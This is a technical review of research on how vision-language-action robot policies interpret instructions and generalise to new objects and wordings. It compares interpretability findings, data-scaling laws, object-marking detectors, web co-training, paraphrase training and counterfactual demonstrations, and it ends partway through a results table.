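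The substituted representation included an image, so the experiment doesn't show that the instruction redirected the arm. In smaller tests, Chen and colleagues varied the instruction and the image separately. When they kept the image fixed and substituted another instruction's representation, π0.5's planned movement shifted towards the demonstration of the task in that instruction. The average cosine between the shift and that demonstration was 0.44, compared with 0.18 for demonstrations of other tasks. On recorded images from a real arm, swapping only the instruction redirected the planned movement in about three quarters of 48 pairs, while swapping only the image did so in about a fifth.

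In π0, a stored representation can replace the instruction. Li averaged the representation of each task's instruction over 20 demonstrations, then gave the robot a blank prompt and added the average back. This raised success from 28% to 94% on Object, from 16% to 82% on Goal, and from 23% to 81% on Spatial.

Li also blended the representations of two tasks to see whether π0 could recombine what it had learned. For example, π0 had been trained to put cream cheese in a bowl and to put the bowl on the cabinet, but not to put cream cheese on the cabinet. On 20 recombined tasks, success rose from 9% to 83% when Li gradually shifted from one task's representation to the other's. Switching between the two familiar prompts halfway through gave 69% success. π0 could already make most of the necessary movements, but the new instruction seldom triggered them in the right combination. Li had to choose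 the two source tasks, which the robot couldn't do itself.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports an even stronger effect from replacing states inside the action expert. When the researchers inserted another task's recorded states into its last two layers, π0.5 followed that task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 cases. This nearly overwrites the movement itself, so it reveals little about how the policy normally chooses a task. The same method worked in only 52.1% of cases on SmolVLA and 57.0% on GR00T N1.5.

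The researchers repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm and moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. The researchers conclude that the action expert stores movements tied to fixed coordinates. But without the inserted states, the same policy went to the object's new position, so it must normally update its movement from the camera image.

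### Information that does not steer the arm

Kim and colleagues took the large path deviations on LIBERO-Para as a sign that models fail to identify the task. That seems to conflict with Yin and Zhang's finding that the planned movement usually stays closest to the right task. But Yin and Zhang tested one planned movement from an opening image, while path deviations are measured over a whole rollout, in which a small early error can grow. A movement can also be closer to the right task than to the other nine tasks and still miss the bowl.

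SmolVLA is the clearest example. Its planned movement was closest to the right task in 51.6% of cases, but it succeeded in only 7% of rollouts with the same paraphrases. Even if every success began with a correct match, about 48% of the failures would have too. Those failures are hard to explain as the model completely losing track of which task it was given.

The figures for VLA-Adapter are less conclusive. It had 67.5% correct matches and succeeded in 56% of rollouts, so most of the matches could have come from successful rollouts. If so, as many as three quarters of its failures could have begun with a movement that resembled another task. Yin and Zhang acknowledge that their averages do not show what the model understood in each failed rollout. Recording both the closest task and the arm's path for each failed rollout would help to resolve this.

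Other results show more directly that a model can contain information about an instruction without acting on it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a simple classifier identified the type of prompt (such as correct, blank or negated) from a model's late layers with over 99% accuracy. Yet π0.5 completed the task in 29 of 30 rollouts when the prompt told it not to. The 99% doesn't measure understanding, because recognising the type of prompt is much easier than identifying the right bowl. The result with negated prompts fits the lookup account, because "do not turn on the stove" is still very close to "turn on the stove".

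The size of a change inside a model is also a poor guide to its effect on the robot's planned movements. Wulff found that reversing directional words, such as "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects on GR00T N1.7's planned movements but changed the overall pattern of its internal representations relatively little. The study compared single predictions with the original demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether the robot would have gone the right way.

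### A single control point in only one of three models

Yin and Zhang repeated the feature replacement layer by layer in SmolVLA and π0.5. The best single layer recovered only 10.5% of the difference in movement in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5, compared with 96.8% in VLA-Adapter. This is probably because of how the models are connected. VLA-Adapter's last block comes directly before its output, whereas π0.5's action expert reads from the backbone at all 18 layers, so replacing the features at one layer leaves the effects of the paraphrase in the other 17.

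Chen and colleagues found support for this in π0.5. For instructions that had triggered the wrong task, they restored the original task's representation. Restoring it at every layer reduced the distance between the planned movement and the original demonstration about 30 times as much as restoring it only at the last layer, but it made the first step of the movement worse.

Wulff found that the instruction's influence was greatest in the early layers of GR00T N1.7's action network but more spread out in π0.5's. The tools for finding these layers may not transfer between models. A faster approximation to activation patching agreed closely with the exact method for GR00T N1.7 (correlation 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09).

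Engineers who wanted to correct a single feature would therefore have to search for it in each model, and π0.5 may not have one. For this reason, Yin and Zhang's redesign adds information from a separate language encoder at different points in different models.

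## Training on more objects, and telling the policy where the object is

Engineers can try to improve how a robot handles new objects without finding the fault inside the model. They can record demonstrations with more objects, mark the requested object in the camera image, add pictures and text from the web to the training data, or edit new objects into old recordings.

### What doubling the number of objects buys

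Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how performance on new objects depends on the number of training objects. In one task, a robot arm picked up a drink bottle, tipped it over a mug and set it down on a coaster. In the other, it picked up a computer mouse and placed it facing forward on a mouse pad. People used a hand-held gripper to record about 120 demonstrations for each of 32 objects, all in one room. An "object" is a bottle with its mug, or a mouse with its pad.

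Lin and colleagues trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 objects. They used all of each object's demonstrations, or a half, a quarter and so on down to 1/32, as long as more than 100 remained in total. Each policy then attempted the task with eight new objects, five times each. A tester gave every step of the task up to three points, and the total as a share of the maximum is the score. These are the scores with all the demonstrations:

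| Training objects | Bottle | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Lin and colleagues fit a power law to the gap between each score and a perfect 1. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the figures above gives almost the same law for both tasks, where N is the number of training objects:

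1 − score ≈ 0.83 × N^(−0.70).

Doubling N multiplies the gap by 2^(−0.70), or 0.62, so each doubling removes about 38% of the remaining gap and raises the score by less than the previous one. The law predicts a gain of 0.32 from going from 1 object to 2, but only 0.03 from going from 32 to 64. A score of 0.99 would take about 550 objects.

That last figure is far outside the tested range and is based on six data points per task. Lin and colleagues similarly predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 room-object pairs on a harder version of the mouse task, where both the room and the object are new. But the law they use also implies a score below zero for a policy trained on one pair, so it can't hold over the whole range.

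Each extra object came with 120 extra demonstrations, so the law combines the effects of variety and quantity. The published scores can be compared with the total held at about 480 demonstrations.

| Training objects | Demonstrations per object | Bottle | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 30 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 32 | 15 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

For bottles, object variety accounts for almost all of the improvement. For computer mice, going from 4 objects to 32 raised the score by 0.10 when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same, and by 0.33 when it grew with the number of objects. Lin and colleagues conclude that variety matters far more than the number of demonstrations, but this is too strong for the mouse task. A mouse is thin and leaves little room for error in the grasp, so the policy may have needed more demonstrations. *The Curse of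 Precision* (2026) similarly argues that generalisation and physical precision are largely separate goals for data collection.

Lin and colleagues recommend recording 50 demonstrations in each of about 32 rooms, with a different object in each room. Policies trained this way succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts on four tasks in new rooms with new objects. For two of the tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, four people collected all the data in one afternoon.

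If a policy can already handle many objects, training it further on only a few may make it worse at handling new ones. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) describes training a general policy further on one, four or eight simulated objects, then testing it on eight others. With the better of two training methods, the policy did worse on the new objects than the original policy after training on one or four objects, and better only after training on eight.

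### Choosing among several objects

Lin and colleagues didn't test whether a policy can choose an object by name. Each policy learned a single task, and no scene contained a second object of the target's category. A score of 0.94 therefore shows that the robot can handle an unfamiliar bottle, but not whether it would fetch the bottle on request with a can beside it.

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) tested that choice in simulation with an apple, an orange, a Rubik's Cube, a mug and a marker. The instruction named the one to grasp. When each object stayed within a few centimetres of its usual place, SmolVLA succeeded 90% of the time. When the objects could be anywhere in an area of 35 by 50 cm, it succeeded 2% of the time after training on 10,000 demonstrations and 1% after 100,000. The same increase in data raised π0.5's success rate from 4% to 6%.

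SmolVLA succeeded in 15% of attempts with a single object in a random position, and in 2% with two objects. A robot that chose between the two objects at random and grasped as well as before would have succeeded about 7% or 8% of the time. Emukpere and colleagues attribute the drop to a failure to select the target. That is probably part of the cause, but the share of attempts in which the robot grasped any object also fell, from 24% to 4%, so the second object seems to have disrupted the robot's movement as well as its choice.

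π0.5 might have done better with a different training method. Emukpere and colleagues trained only its action expert, and a version of π0.5 with a frozen backbone also did poorly on LIBERO-Para. The extra demonstrations showed the same five objects, so the experiment doesn't test whether a wider range of objects would teach a policy to choose. It does show that a very large number of demonstrations may not be enough.

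### Marking the object in the image

Another approach is to give the choice to a separate network. A detector finds the named object in the camera image and marks it, and the policy learns to act on whatever the mark indicates. Stone, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Object Manipulation using Pre-Trained Vision-Language Models*, did this with a system called MOO. It works in four steps:

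1. It splits an instruction such as "pick stuffed toy whale" into the action and the object's description.
2. A detector called OWL-ViT, which learned from pictures and text on the web, looks for the described object in the first camera image and draws a box around it.
3. MOO marks the pixel at the centre of the box in an extra image layer.
4. The policy receives the camera images, the extra layer and the action, but not the object's name.

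The policy never has to interpret an unfamiliar noun. The detector also stays frozen during training, so it keeps its ability to recognize objects that are missing from the robot recordings.

With 106 training objects, MOO picked up familiar objects 98% of the time and unfamiliar ones 79% of the time. When Stone and colleagues reduced the training set to 53 objects, success on unfamiliar objects was still 75%, but with 16 objects it fell to 19%. The policy trained on 16 objects still picked up familiar ones 88% of the time, but marking the object's location didn't make up for its lack of experience with different shapes.

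MOO also needed a large amount of data. When Stone and colleagues kept all 106 objects but halved the demonstrations of each, success on unfamiliar objects dropped from 79% to 38%. Halving the number of objects caused a much smaller drop, which is hard to reconcile with the advice to put variety first. MOO had to learn several skills across many categories, whereas each policy in the bottle and mouse experiments learned one task.

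Stone and colleagues often had to reword an object's name for the detector, describing a Pepsi can as a "blue soda can" and an egg separator as a "large pink cooking spoon". Most descriptions worked on the first attempt, but a user who asks for the egg separator won't reword the name for the detector. In this design, a paraphrase can cause the detector to fail instead of the policy. MOO also required instructions in a fixed format and couldn't handle descriptions such as "the small object to the left of the plate".

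### Boxes instead of dots

In *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) marked the whole object with a box, which also indicates its size. They recorded with a hand-held gripper fitted with a laser pointer. The person holding it points the laser at the target, says its name and performs the task. A segmentation model then outlines the object under the laser dot and turns the outline into a box for every frame.

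They collected 1,600 demonstrations for each of four tasks, with 25 for each of 16 kinds of object in each of four rooms. The tasks were throwing away a piece of rubbish, fetching a drink from a shelf, pressing a button and pouring from a container, always with similar objects nearby. The table compares policies that receive the target in different ways. Each score is the average of eight published scores, one for each task with each of two kinds of distractor.

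| Policy | How it receives the target | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Text | 32 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Text | 47 |
| Diffusion policy | Text | 49 |
| Diffusion policy | A point on the object | 72 |
| Diffusion policy | A box around the object | 91 |

A diffusion policy produces movements by removing noise step by step, much like π0.5's action expert. The three diffusion policies used the same network design, recordings and training schedule, so the difference between 49% and 91% is good evidence that the mark itself helps. The comparison even favoured text, because the policy given text attempted only objects from training, while half of the objects the other two attempted were new.

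The detector makes the results on new objects less impressive. Wu and colleagues used a fast detector that they had trained on their own labelled images, partly because general-purpose detectors had trouble telling drink brands apart. A standard detector recognises only the categories in its training labels, so the test objects were probably new to the policy but not to the detector. If so, the experiment shows that the policy can handle a new object once the detector has located it. MOO's 79% is a better measure of how well a complete system handles a new name.

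### A different curve from similar data

Wu and colleagues also trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 kinds of object and tested them on 16 others in a new room. With 16 training objects, the score was about 85%. Of the four curves they fitted to the gap between the score and a perfect score, an exponential fitted best. It accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the rubbish task and 99.9% in the drink task, compared with 94.4% and 99.2% for a power law.

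Under a power law, each doubling of the number of objects removes the same proportion of the gap. Under a simple exponential, each added object does. Suppose the gap is 0.25 with 8 objects and 0.15 with 16. The two curves then make these predictions:

| Training objects | Gap under a power law | Gap under an exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
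| 64 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The choice of curve hardly matters up to 16 objects but makes a large difference to anyone planning to collect 64. Wu and colleagues are mistaken in arguing that their exponential curve better reflects diminishing returns because a power law implies unlimited growth. The power law describes the gap, which shrinks towards zero, so the score can't rise above 1. For large numbers of objects, the exponential predicts higher scores than the power law.

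Five points per task are too few to settle the matter. When Wu and colleagues fitted a power law to the logarithms of their data, the exponents were −0.76 and −0.72, so each doubling removes 41% or 39% of the gap, almost the same as before. Both confidence intervals include the −0.70 from the bottle and mouse tasks. The agreement is notable because these objects came from many categories, but it may be partly a coincidence, since Wu and colleagues' score also rewards speed.

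The choice of objects to record also matters. Wu and colleagues trained 20 policies on different random sets of eight objects. In the rubbish task, where shapes vary a lot, sets with more varied shapes gave much better results. In the drink task, where most containers look alike, variety in shape made less difference.

### When the detector is wrong

A policy that depends on a mark can fail whenever the detector fails. Wu and colleagues tested this by deleting boxes at random, or by moving and resizing them. They also tested a safeguard in which the policy keeps the first image, with its box, for reference throughout the attempt. The scores (%) are averages over the rubbish and drink tasks.

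| Fault in the boxes | Without the first image | With the first image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 90.5 |
| 20% missing | 71.2 | 89.6 |
| 60% missing | 25.7 | 80.8 |
| Shifted and resized by up to 10% | 80.4 | 90.1 |
| Shifted and resized by up to 30% | 38.6 | 84.4 |

The first image makes the policy far less sensitive to missing or inaccurate boxes. But the test doesn't include a box around the wrong object, which is the most likely result of a misunderstood name. The first image could make that error worse, because a wrong box in it would remain in the policy's input for the whole attempt.

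Stone and colleagues moved MOO's mark by hand in a small test with five attempts per condition. The robot succeeded in all five with the mark at the object's centre and in four with the mark elsewhere on the object. With the mark on the table, either less or more than 5 cm from the object, it succeeded in three in each case. Sometimes the arm went to the wrong spot before correcting itself. Stone and colleagues suggest that the policy pays attention to what objects are as well as to the mark. Since the policy didn't receive the object's name, it may just have reached for a graspable object near the mark, which could easily be the wrong one in a crowded scene.

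### Joint training with images and text from the web

A developer can also keep a single network and train it on web data alongside the robot recordings. The *GR-3 Technical Report* describes how ByteDance did this. The image-and-text examples train only the backbone, which learns to predict the next word of the text. The robot recordings train both the backbone and the action expert. The two errors count equally:

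total loss = text loss + movement loss.

The text loss helps the backbone retain words that never occur in the robot recordings. As the trials with held-out objects showed, removing the web data made GR-3 much worse on unfamiliar objects but not on familiar ones.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *π0.5*, with a different robot and dataset. They asked the robot to put one of five objects into a drawer or sink, and placed the requested object farther away than the others so that reaching for the nearest one wouldn't work. In the test of unfamiliar categories, the objects were a funnel, a pill bottle, a grill lighter, an ordinary lighter and safety goggles. The robot did significantly worse on these when its training data didn't include the web material.

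Across longer household jobs, such as making a bed and putting dishes in a sink, removing the web data made no significant difference overall. The clearest loss was in putting items into a drawer, the job with the widest range of objects. Two companies have therefore found that web data mainly helps with unfamiliar objects, making it the best-replicated remedy. But each unfamiliar-category result for π0.5 comes from the same five objects.

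Web data did not replace robot data, since removing recordings from other types of robot lowered π0.5's performance on both familiar and unfamiliar objects. Black and colleagues also varied the number of homes and other places in the recordings from 3 to 104 while keeping the amount of data the same. With more places, the robot got better at choosing the named object and putting it away, and it improved faster on familiar categories than on unfamiliar ones. Each new home brought its own household objects, so the result partly reflects object variety.

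### Painting new objects into old recordings

A recording of a robot picking up a bag of crisps can become a recording of it picking up a cloth if software repaints the bag in every frame. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience*, built a system called ROSIE to do this:

1. A language model or a person proposes a replacement, such as a blue microfibre cloth.
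2. A detector outlines the original object in each frame.
3. An image generator paints the replacement inside the outline and leaves the rest of the frame alone.
4. ROSIE changes the instruction to match, for example from "pick green rice chip bag" to "pick blue microfiber cloth".
5. The recorded movement stays the same.

Yu and colleagues then trained a policy on equal shares of original and edited recordings. ROSIE can also add distractors or replace the surroundings. After ROSIE painted a metal sink over a drawer in the recordings, the trained robot could put objects into a real sink. GenAug, a system from about the same time, also added new objects to real recordings. According to Yu and colleagues, it used depth information and required people to supply outlines and three-dimensional models of the objects.

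This method takes little effort because it leaves the movement unchanged, but that is also its main limitation. Editing can provide new appearances and names but no new experience of handling, so the new object has to suit the old grasp. A tall bottle painted over a flat packet would teach the robot to grasp the bottle at the wrong height, and a real cloth folds and slips in ways that a painted one doesn't.

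It may not teach the name very well either. In an edited recording, the arm goes to the same place as in the original, so a policy can reproduce the movement without connecting the word "cloth" to the object. The edited examples would train the policy to use the instruction more effectively if the scene also contained a bag of crisps and another recording showed the arm going to that instead.

GR-3 and π0.5 use much simpler image changes in training. For π0.5, these are slight crops, rotations and changes of colour. These changes make the policy less sensitive to lighting and camera position but don't introduce new objects.

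### What each route needs

The routes help with different parts of the task: recognising the name, going to the right object and grasping it.

| Route | What it needs | Where it helps most | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations with more objects | Dozens of varied objects and people to record them | Grasping | Choosing the object by name |
| A mark on the object | A detector that knows the name, and demonstrations with marks | Going to the right object | Detector errors and unfamiliar shapes |
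| Joint training with web data | A large set of images and text, and control over the model's training | Knowing the name | Grasping |
| Edited recordings | Existing recordings, a detector and an image generator | Unfamiliar appearances | Objects that need a new movement |

The instruction-following and success rates can help a developer choose between these two approaches. A robot that goes to the right object but drops it needs more varied objects in its training. If it goes to the wrong object, marking the right one is the more direct remedy, provided a detector can find it. A developer may need both, since MOO's success rate on unfamiliar objects was 19% after training on 16 objects and 79% after training on 106, with the same detector.

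If the developer knows which objects the robot will meet, recording those objects may be easier than trying to make the policy generalise. ByteDance's headset recordings greatly improved GR-3's success with the objects they showed. People could make about 450 of these recordings in an hour, compared with 250 when they steered a robot. This approach suits a warehouse with a fixed catalogue better than a home, where someone can bring in a new object at any time.

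## Training for new wording: more phrasings, contrasting demonstrations and separate language encoders

If a robot can operate a stove but fails when someone calls it a cooker, recording more objects does little to help. Developers can instead pair each demonstration with more phrasings of the instruction, add training examples that require the policy to use both the instruction and the scene, or change the part of the network that processes the instruction.

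### More sentences for the same recording

The easiest of these methods keeps the recordings unchanged and gives each one several instructions. According to Watts and Cui, two earlier systems, DIAL and SPRINT, used language models or vision-language models to write new instructions for existing data. During training, the software can pick one of a recording's instructions at random each time it uses that recording. This trains the network to produce the same movement for every wording.

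*From Intention to Execution* fine-tuned π0 on BridgeData V2 with and without added paraphrases, then tested both versions on the original instructions and on three kinds of changed instructions. Each cell gives the success rate (%) with the original instructions, then with the changed ones.

| Change to the instruction | Trained without paraphrases | Trained with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| A less common verb | 47.6 → 38.5 | 56.6 → 45.1 |
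| The object's appearance instead of its name | 59.8 → 43.1 | 70.5 → 41.3 |
| A remark ruling out an irrelevant object | 46.5 → 22.2 | 55.2 → 33.0 |

Adding paraphrases raised success with the original instructions by 9 to 11 points. The gains with changed instructions were no larger, at 7 points for verbs and 11 for negation, and success fell by 2 points for descriptions such as "purple object". The model improved overall but did not clearly become more robust. With new verbs, it reached the right object in 98.6% of rollouts, up from 88.9%, so the paraphrases did help it choose what to pick up, but it still failed to finish more than half of those tasks.

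Watts and Cui used the same paraphrase-trained π0 in their experiments and estimate that the paraphrases improved its success rate on naturally worded requests by 20% in relative terms. This is only about four percentage points, because the model succeeded on just 23% to 26% of these requests. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" could still change its success rate by 61 points.

### Seven Greek phrasings per task

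Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies*, isolated the effect of variety more carefully. They wanted a robot to follow Greek instructions, but no Greek robot data existed, so they had a language model rewrite English instructions in Greek. They then trained a policy on the ten tasks of LIBERO's Goal suite, giving instructions in English half the time and in Greek the other half.

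Kirouane and colleagues trained one version of the policy on a single Greek sentence per task and the other on seven. Greek made up the same share of the training data in both, so the versions differed only in the variety of wording. They trained each version three times from different random seeds and tested it with Greek instructions written by a different language model. The table gives success rates (%) with the training wording, then with the new wording.

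| Greek phrasings per task | First run | Second run | Third run | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 48.6 → 17.8 | 80.2 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 40.8 | 23.3 points |
| Seven | 52.0 → 39.6 | 64.8 → 53.6 | 84.8 → 71.4 | 12.3 points |

Training with seven phrasings roughly halved the drop, and every run with seven phrasings lost less than any run with one. But six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so chance alone would separate the groups this completely 10% of the time. The extra Greek sentences also lowered success with English instructions by 3.6 points.

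The table also shows that a single run can be misleading. With one phrasing per task, Greek success ranged from 48.6% to 80.2% across three runs that differed only in random seed. English success varied by only one point across the same runs, so a developer who checked the English results would not have noticed the instability. Most of the other studies of training remedies trained each version only once.

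The policy needed the extra sentences much less in English. Kirouane and colleagues replaced nouns in seven of the ten English instructions, for example "stove" with "hob" and "cabinet" with "cupboard", and success fell by an average of 4.7 points. The new Greek instructions changed a content word in only five, yet success fell five times as much. One of those changes was a mistranslation that turned the rack into a wine store, but both versions of the policy received it, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. More phrasings may therefore help most in languages where the backbone is weakest.

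Kirouane and colleagues compared one phrasing with seven only on the ten Goal tasks, so it isn't clear that training on more phrasings helps with a larger set of tasks. On the 90 tasks of LIBERO-90, a policy trained on one Greek phrasing per task succeeded in 27.4% of rollouts with correct Greek instructions and 20.5% with instructions for a different task. Changing the wording lowered success by only 1.6 points, because the policy made so little use of the instructions to begin with.

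Training on extra phrasings addresses failures where unfamiliar wording disrupts a policy or makes it choose the wrong task. It can't stop a policy from choosing its task based on the scene instead of the instruction, because each new phrasing is paired with the same picture and movement. One of the bilingual policies, trained on the Long suite, completed the usual task in 87.8% of rollouts with the correct English instruction and in 83.4% with an instruction for a different task.

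### The same instruction in a rearranged scene

Chen and colleagues took the opposite approach and left the sentences alone. By their lookup argument, ordinary demonstrations let a policy go straight from the instruction to a familiar movement because that movement hardly varies. Their remedy, Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT), adds demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different movement. In LIBERO, they made these from existing recordings:

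1. Take a demonstration with scene s, instruction ℓ and movement a.
2. Mirror the scene from left to right, from front to back or both, and shift some objects if necessary. This gives a new scene s′. The robot stays where it is.
3. Transform the path of the gripper in the same way.
4. Have a controller follow the new path in simulation and record the movement a′ that the arm actually makes. Discard the attempt if it doesn't complete the task.
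5. Train on the original and its counterpart in the same update.

Step 4 is necessary because an arm whose base stays in place can't simply mirror its joint movements. Step 5 adds the two ordinary errors together:

ECT loss = loss(s, ℓ, a) + loss(s′, ℓ, a′).

In the earlier example, the bowl was always 20 cm to the left. Mirroring adds recordings with the bowl on the right, so a policy can no longer fit the data using the sentence alone.

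Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 in three ways, with three random seeds each, and tested the resulting models on the corrected version of LIBERO-PRO. All three methods froze the language part of the backbone and used the same number of training steps. The figures are success rates (%) averaged over the four suites.

| Training | Original | Reworded | New appearance | Objects swapped | Different task requested |
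|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 95 | 94 | 81 | 36 | 21 |
| Mirrored demonstrations added | 95 | 94 | 79 | 56 | 30 |
| Mirrored demonstrations, trained in pairs | 96 | 95 | 80 | 59 | 28 |

The new demonstrations account for 20 of the 23 points gained on swapped objects, and training in pairs adds the other three. None of the swapped test layouts closely matched a mirrored training layout, so the policy had not simply trained on the test layouts. GR00T-N1.7 also improved, from an average of 1% to 20%. However, Chen and colleagues compared a model trained on all four suites with official versions trained on one suite each, so the new demonstrations may not account for all of that improvement.

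ECT had almost no effect on performance with reworded instructions, which had caused little trouble in this test anyway. Chen and colleagues did not test ECT on the harder paraphrases in LIBERO-Para. ECT supplies no new words, so there is little reason to expect large gains on those paraphrases.

The improvement when a different task was requested was uneven and depended on what the training data varied. In the Spatial suite, when the instruction named a new destination, the ordinary π0.5 still put the bowl in its original destination in 29 of 30 rollouts, compared with 3 for the ECT version. When the instruction named a new object, both versions still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction is about a bowl, and mirroring the scene doesn't change that. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the ordinary version also had its language model fine-tuned, but the pattern is what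 one would expect if a policy learns only the distinctions its data require.

### Why front-to-back mirroring failed

When Chen and colleagues first applied ECT to the Object suite, they mirrored the scenes from front to back, and success in the unchanged scenes fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring changed the required movement but left the most prominent objects in much the same parts of the camera image, so the network had to produce two different movements for nearly identical inputs.

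When Chen and colleagues also shifted the mirrored objects, ordinary success returned to 97%. Mirroring from left to right did not cause this problem and gave 93%. Contrasting demonstrations therefore need a visible difference that the policy can use to choose the correct movement, because otherwise they remove the shortcut without replacing it.

But a visible difference was not enough to solve the original problem. In these early runs, each confined to one suite, success with swapped objects stayed below 8% for every construction that preserved ordinary performance. It reached 71% only in the larger experiment, which combined several constructions, covered all four suites and trained different parts of the network. The early runs show why one construction failed, but they don't establish which of these changes raised success in the larger experiment.

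### Four hundred demonstrations on a real arm

The trial with a real UR5e arm compared repeating demonstrations in one layout with spreading them over several. Chen and colleagues gave each policy 400 demonstrations of putting one of four objects in a box. The standard policy was trained on 100 per object in a single layout, while the ECT policies were trained on 25 per object in each of four layouts. People set up the four layouts and demonstrated the task in them by hand.

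| Test | Standard | Four layouts | Four layouts, trained in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40/40 | 37/40 | 37/40 |
| Reworded instruction | 19/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| New appearance, usual position | 9/10 | 9/10 | 10/10 |
| Unseen positions | 3/40 | 30/40 | 35/40 |
| White coffee can, unseen positions | 0/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Two cans swapped | 4/20 | 12/14 | 20/20 |

The improvement from 3 to 35 successes at unseen positions is far too large to be luck. The difference between 30 and 35 could easily be due to chance, so this test provides little evidence about the value of pairing. For the swapped cans, Chen and colleagues trained separate ECT policies without the layout that matched the test.

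The standard policy already scored 19 of 20 on the rewording test, which left almost no room for improvement, and the test used only one mild rewording. A developer who had run only this test would have concluded that the standard policy was fine.

A white coffee can that never appeared in training replaced one of another colour. The standard policy coped well with new appearances at the usual positions but failed all ten attempts when the white can was elsewhere. A single score for "unseen objects" would have hidden that the policy's main difficulty was the position.

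The trial doesn't show that mirrored layouts are better than any other kind of variation. A third policy, trained on 400 demonstrations with the objects in random positions, would have tested that. Collecting demonstrations in more than one layout is still an easy change, since it requires no additional recordings.

Some datasets already contain suitable contrasts. In CALVIN, for example, the fixtures are in different places on each training desk. Chen and colleagues trained on pairs from different desks and raised the share of five-instruction chains completed from 58% to 76% without any new demonstrations. Mirrored and shifted demonstrations reached 71% when paired. Each figure comes from one training run, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain.

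### The same scene with another instruction

ECT makes the policy depend on the scene, but not necessarily on the instruction. If each mirrored layout is still paired with only one task, the policy can infer the task from the layout alone. To prevent this, the training data must pair the same camera image with different instructions and movements.

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, created such examples mainly for a wheeled robot that follows directions. Suppose a recording shows it driving straight down a walkway. The procedure is as follows:

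1. Divide the recording into short pieces, each matching a simple command such as "turn left" or "go forward".
2. At the end of a piece, show the image to a vision-language model and ask what else the robot could have done there. It might suggest "turn right at the orange table", together with the simple command "turn right".
3. Give the image and the simple command to a small policy, trained on the same recordings, which produces a short movement.
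4. Add the new instruction and movement to the training data as an alternative ending.

The small policy is easier to train than the final one because its commands come directly from the recorded movements. Every example with the command "turn left" shows a left turn, so the policy is unlikely to learn to ignore the command.

Glossop and colleagues justify the method with information theory. Let o be the image, ℓ the instruction, a the movement and c the simple command. The information that the instruction adds about the movement, once the image is known, is at least

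H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o),

where H measures uncertainty in bits. If an image always goes with "go forward", both terms are zero and the instruction may add nothing. If it goes equally often with three commands, and each instruction corresponds to exactly one of them, the first term is log₂ 3 = 1.6 bits and the second is zero. A policy then can't predict the movement well without using the instruction. Glossop and colleagues acknowledge that the link between this bound and their actual data is only approximate.

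In three environments with 27 instructions, the robot did 27% better than one trained without the added examples. This probably means percentage points, since they also report that the success rate doubled. They found another 27% improvement when a robot arm had to pick up and place objects with distractors nearby.

CAST needs no new recordings or simulator, but its examples are less reliable than ECT's. ECT keeps only movements that complete the task in simulation. The robot never carries out CAST's alternative endings, so a turn towards the orange table may not lead there. The endings are also short, and the training data contain no images of what the robot would see after the turn.

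### Teaching a world-action model where to look

In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (November 2026) present a method that also doesn't need the alternative movements. They worked with world-action models, the video-based alternative to VLAs. They first trained one, OpenWAM, on full contrasting demonstrations, which share an opening image but have different requests. Its success rate in new scenes rose from 11% to 48%. But recording such demonstrations requires recreating the exact starting scene, which is usually impossible with a public dataset.

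Their alternative, linear decodability supervision, needs only the recorded images, a set of instructions and outlines of the objects:

1. Pair one image with several instructions, each naming a different object or destination.
2. Use the outlines to label which parts of the image belong to the named target.
3. Attach a simple linear classifier to each of three layers of the network, and train it to predict those labels from the network's internal representation of the image.
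4. Update the whole network on both tasks, then remove the classifiers.

The training error is

total loss = movement loss + 0.25 × target-finding loss.

Since the image is the same for every instruction, the classifiers can identify the target only if the representation changes with the words. In one layer of OpenWAM, the part of the representation that depended on the instruction became about four times as strong, while the part associated with the habitual target weakened slightly. Ji and colleagues also raised OpenWAM's success on a set of picking tasks from 4% to 53% without any training, by amplifying the instruction-dependent part. The model's representation evidently already encoded which object the instruction named, but too weakly to override the habitual target.

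They tested three models on LIBERO-CF and LangGap, the two benchmarks with instructions for different tasks in familiar scenes. Each cell gives the rate (%) before and after the extra training.

| Model | LIBERO-CF, completed requested task | LIBERO-CF, completed training task | LangGap, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5 → 74.6 | 60.5 → 12.3 | 37.5 → 71.4 |
| OpenWAM | 5.1 → 65.1 | 80.9 → 11.4 | 19.9 → 60.7 |
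| LingBot-VA | 12.3 → 29.8 | 48.1 → 28.9 | 16.3 → 21.5 |

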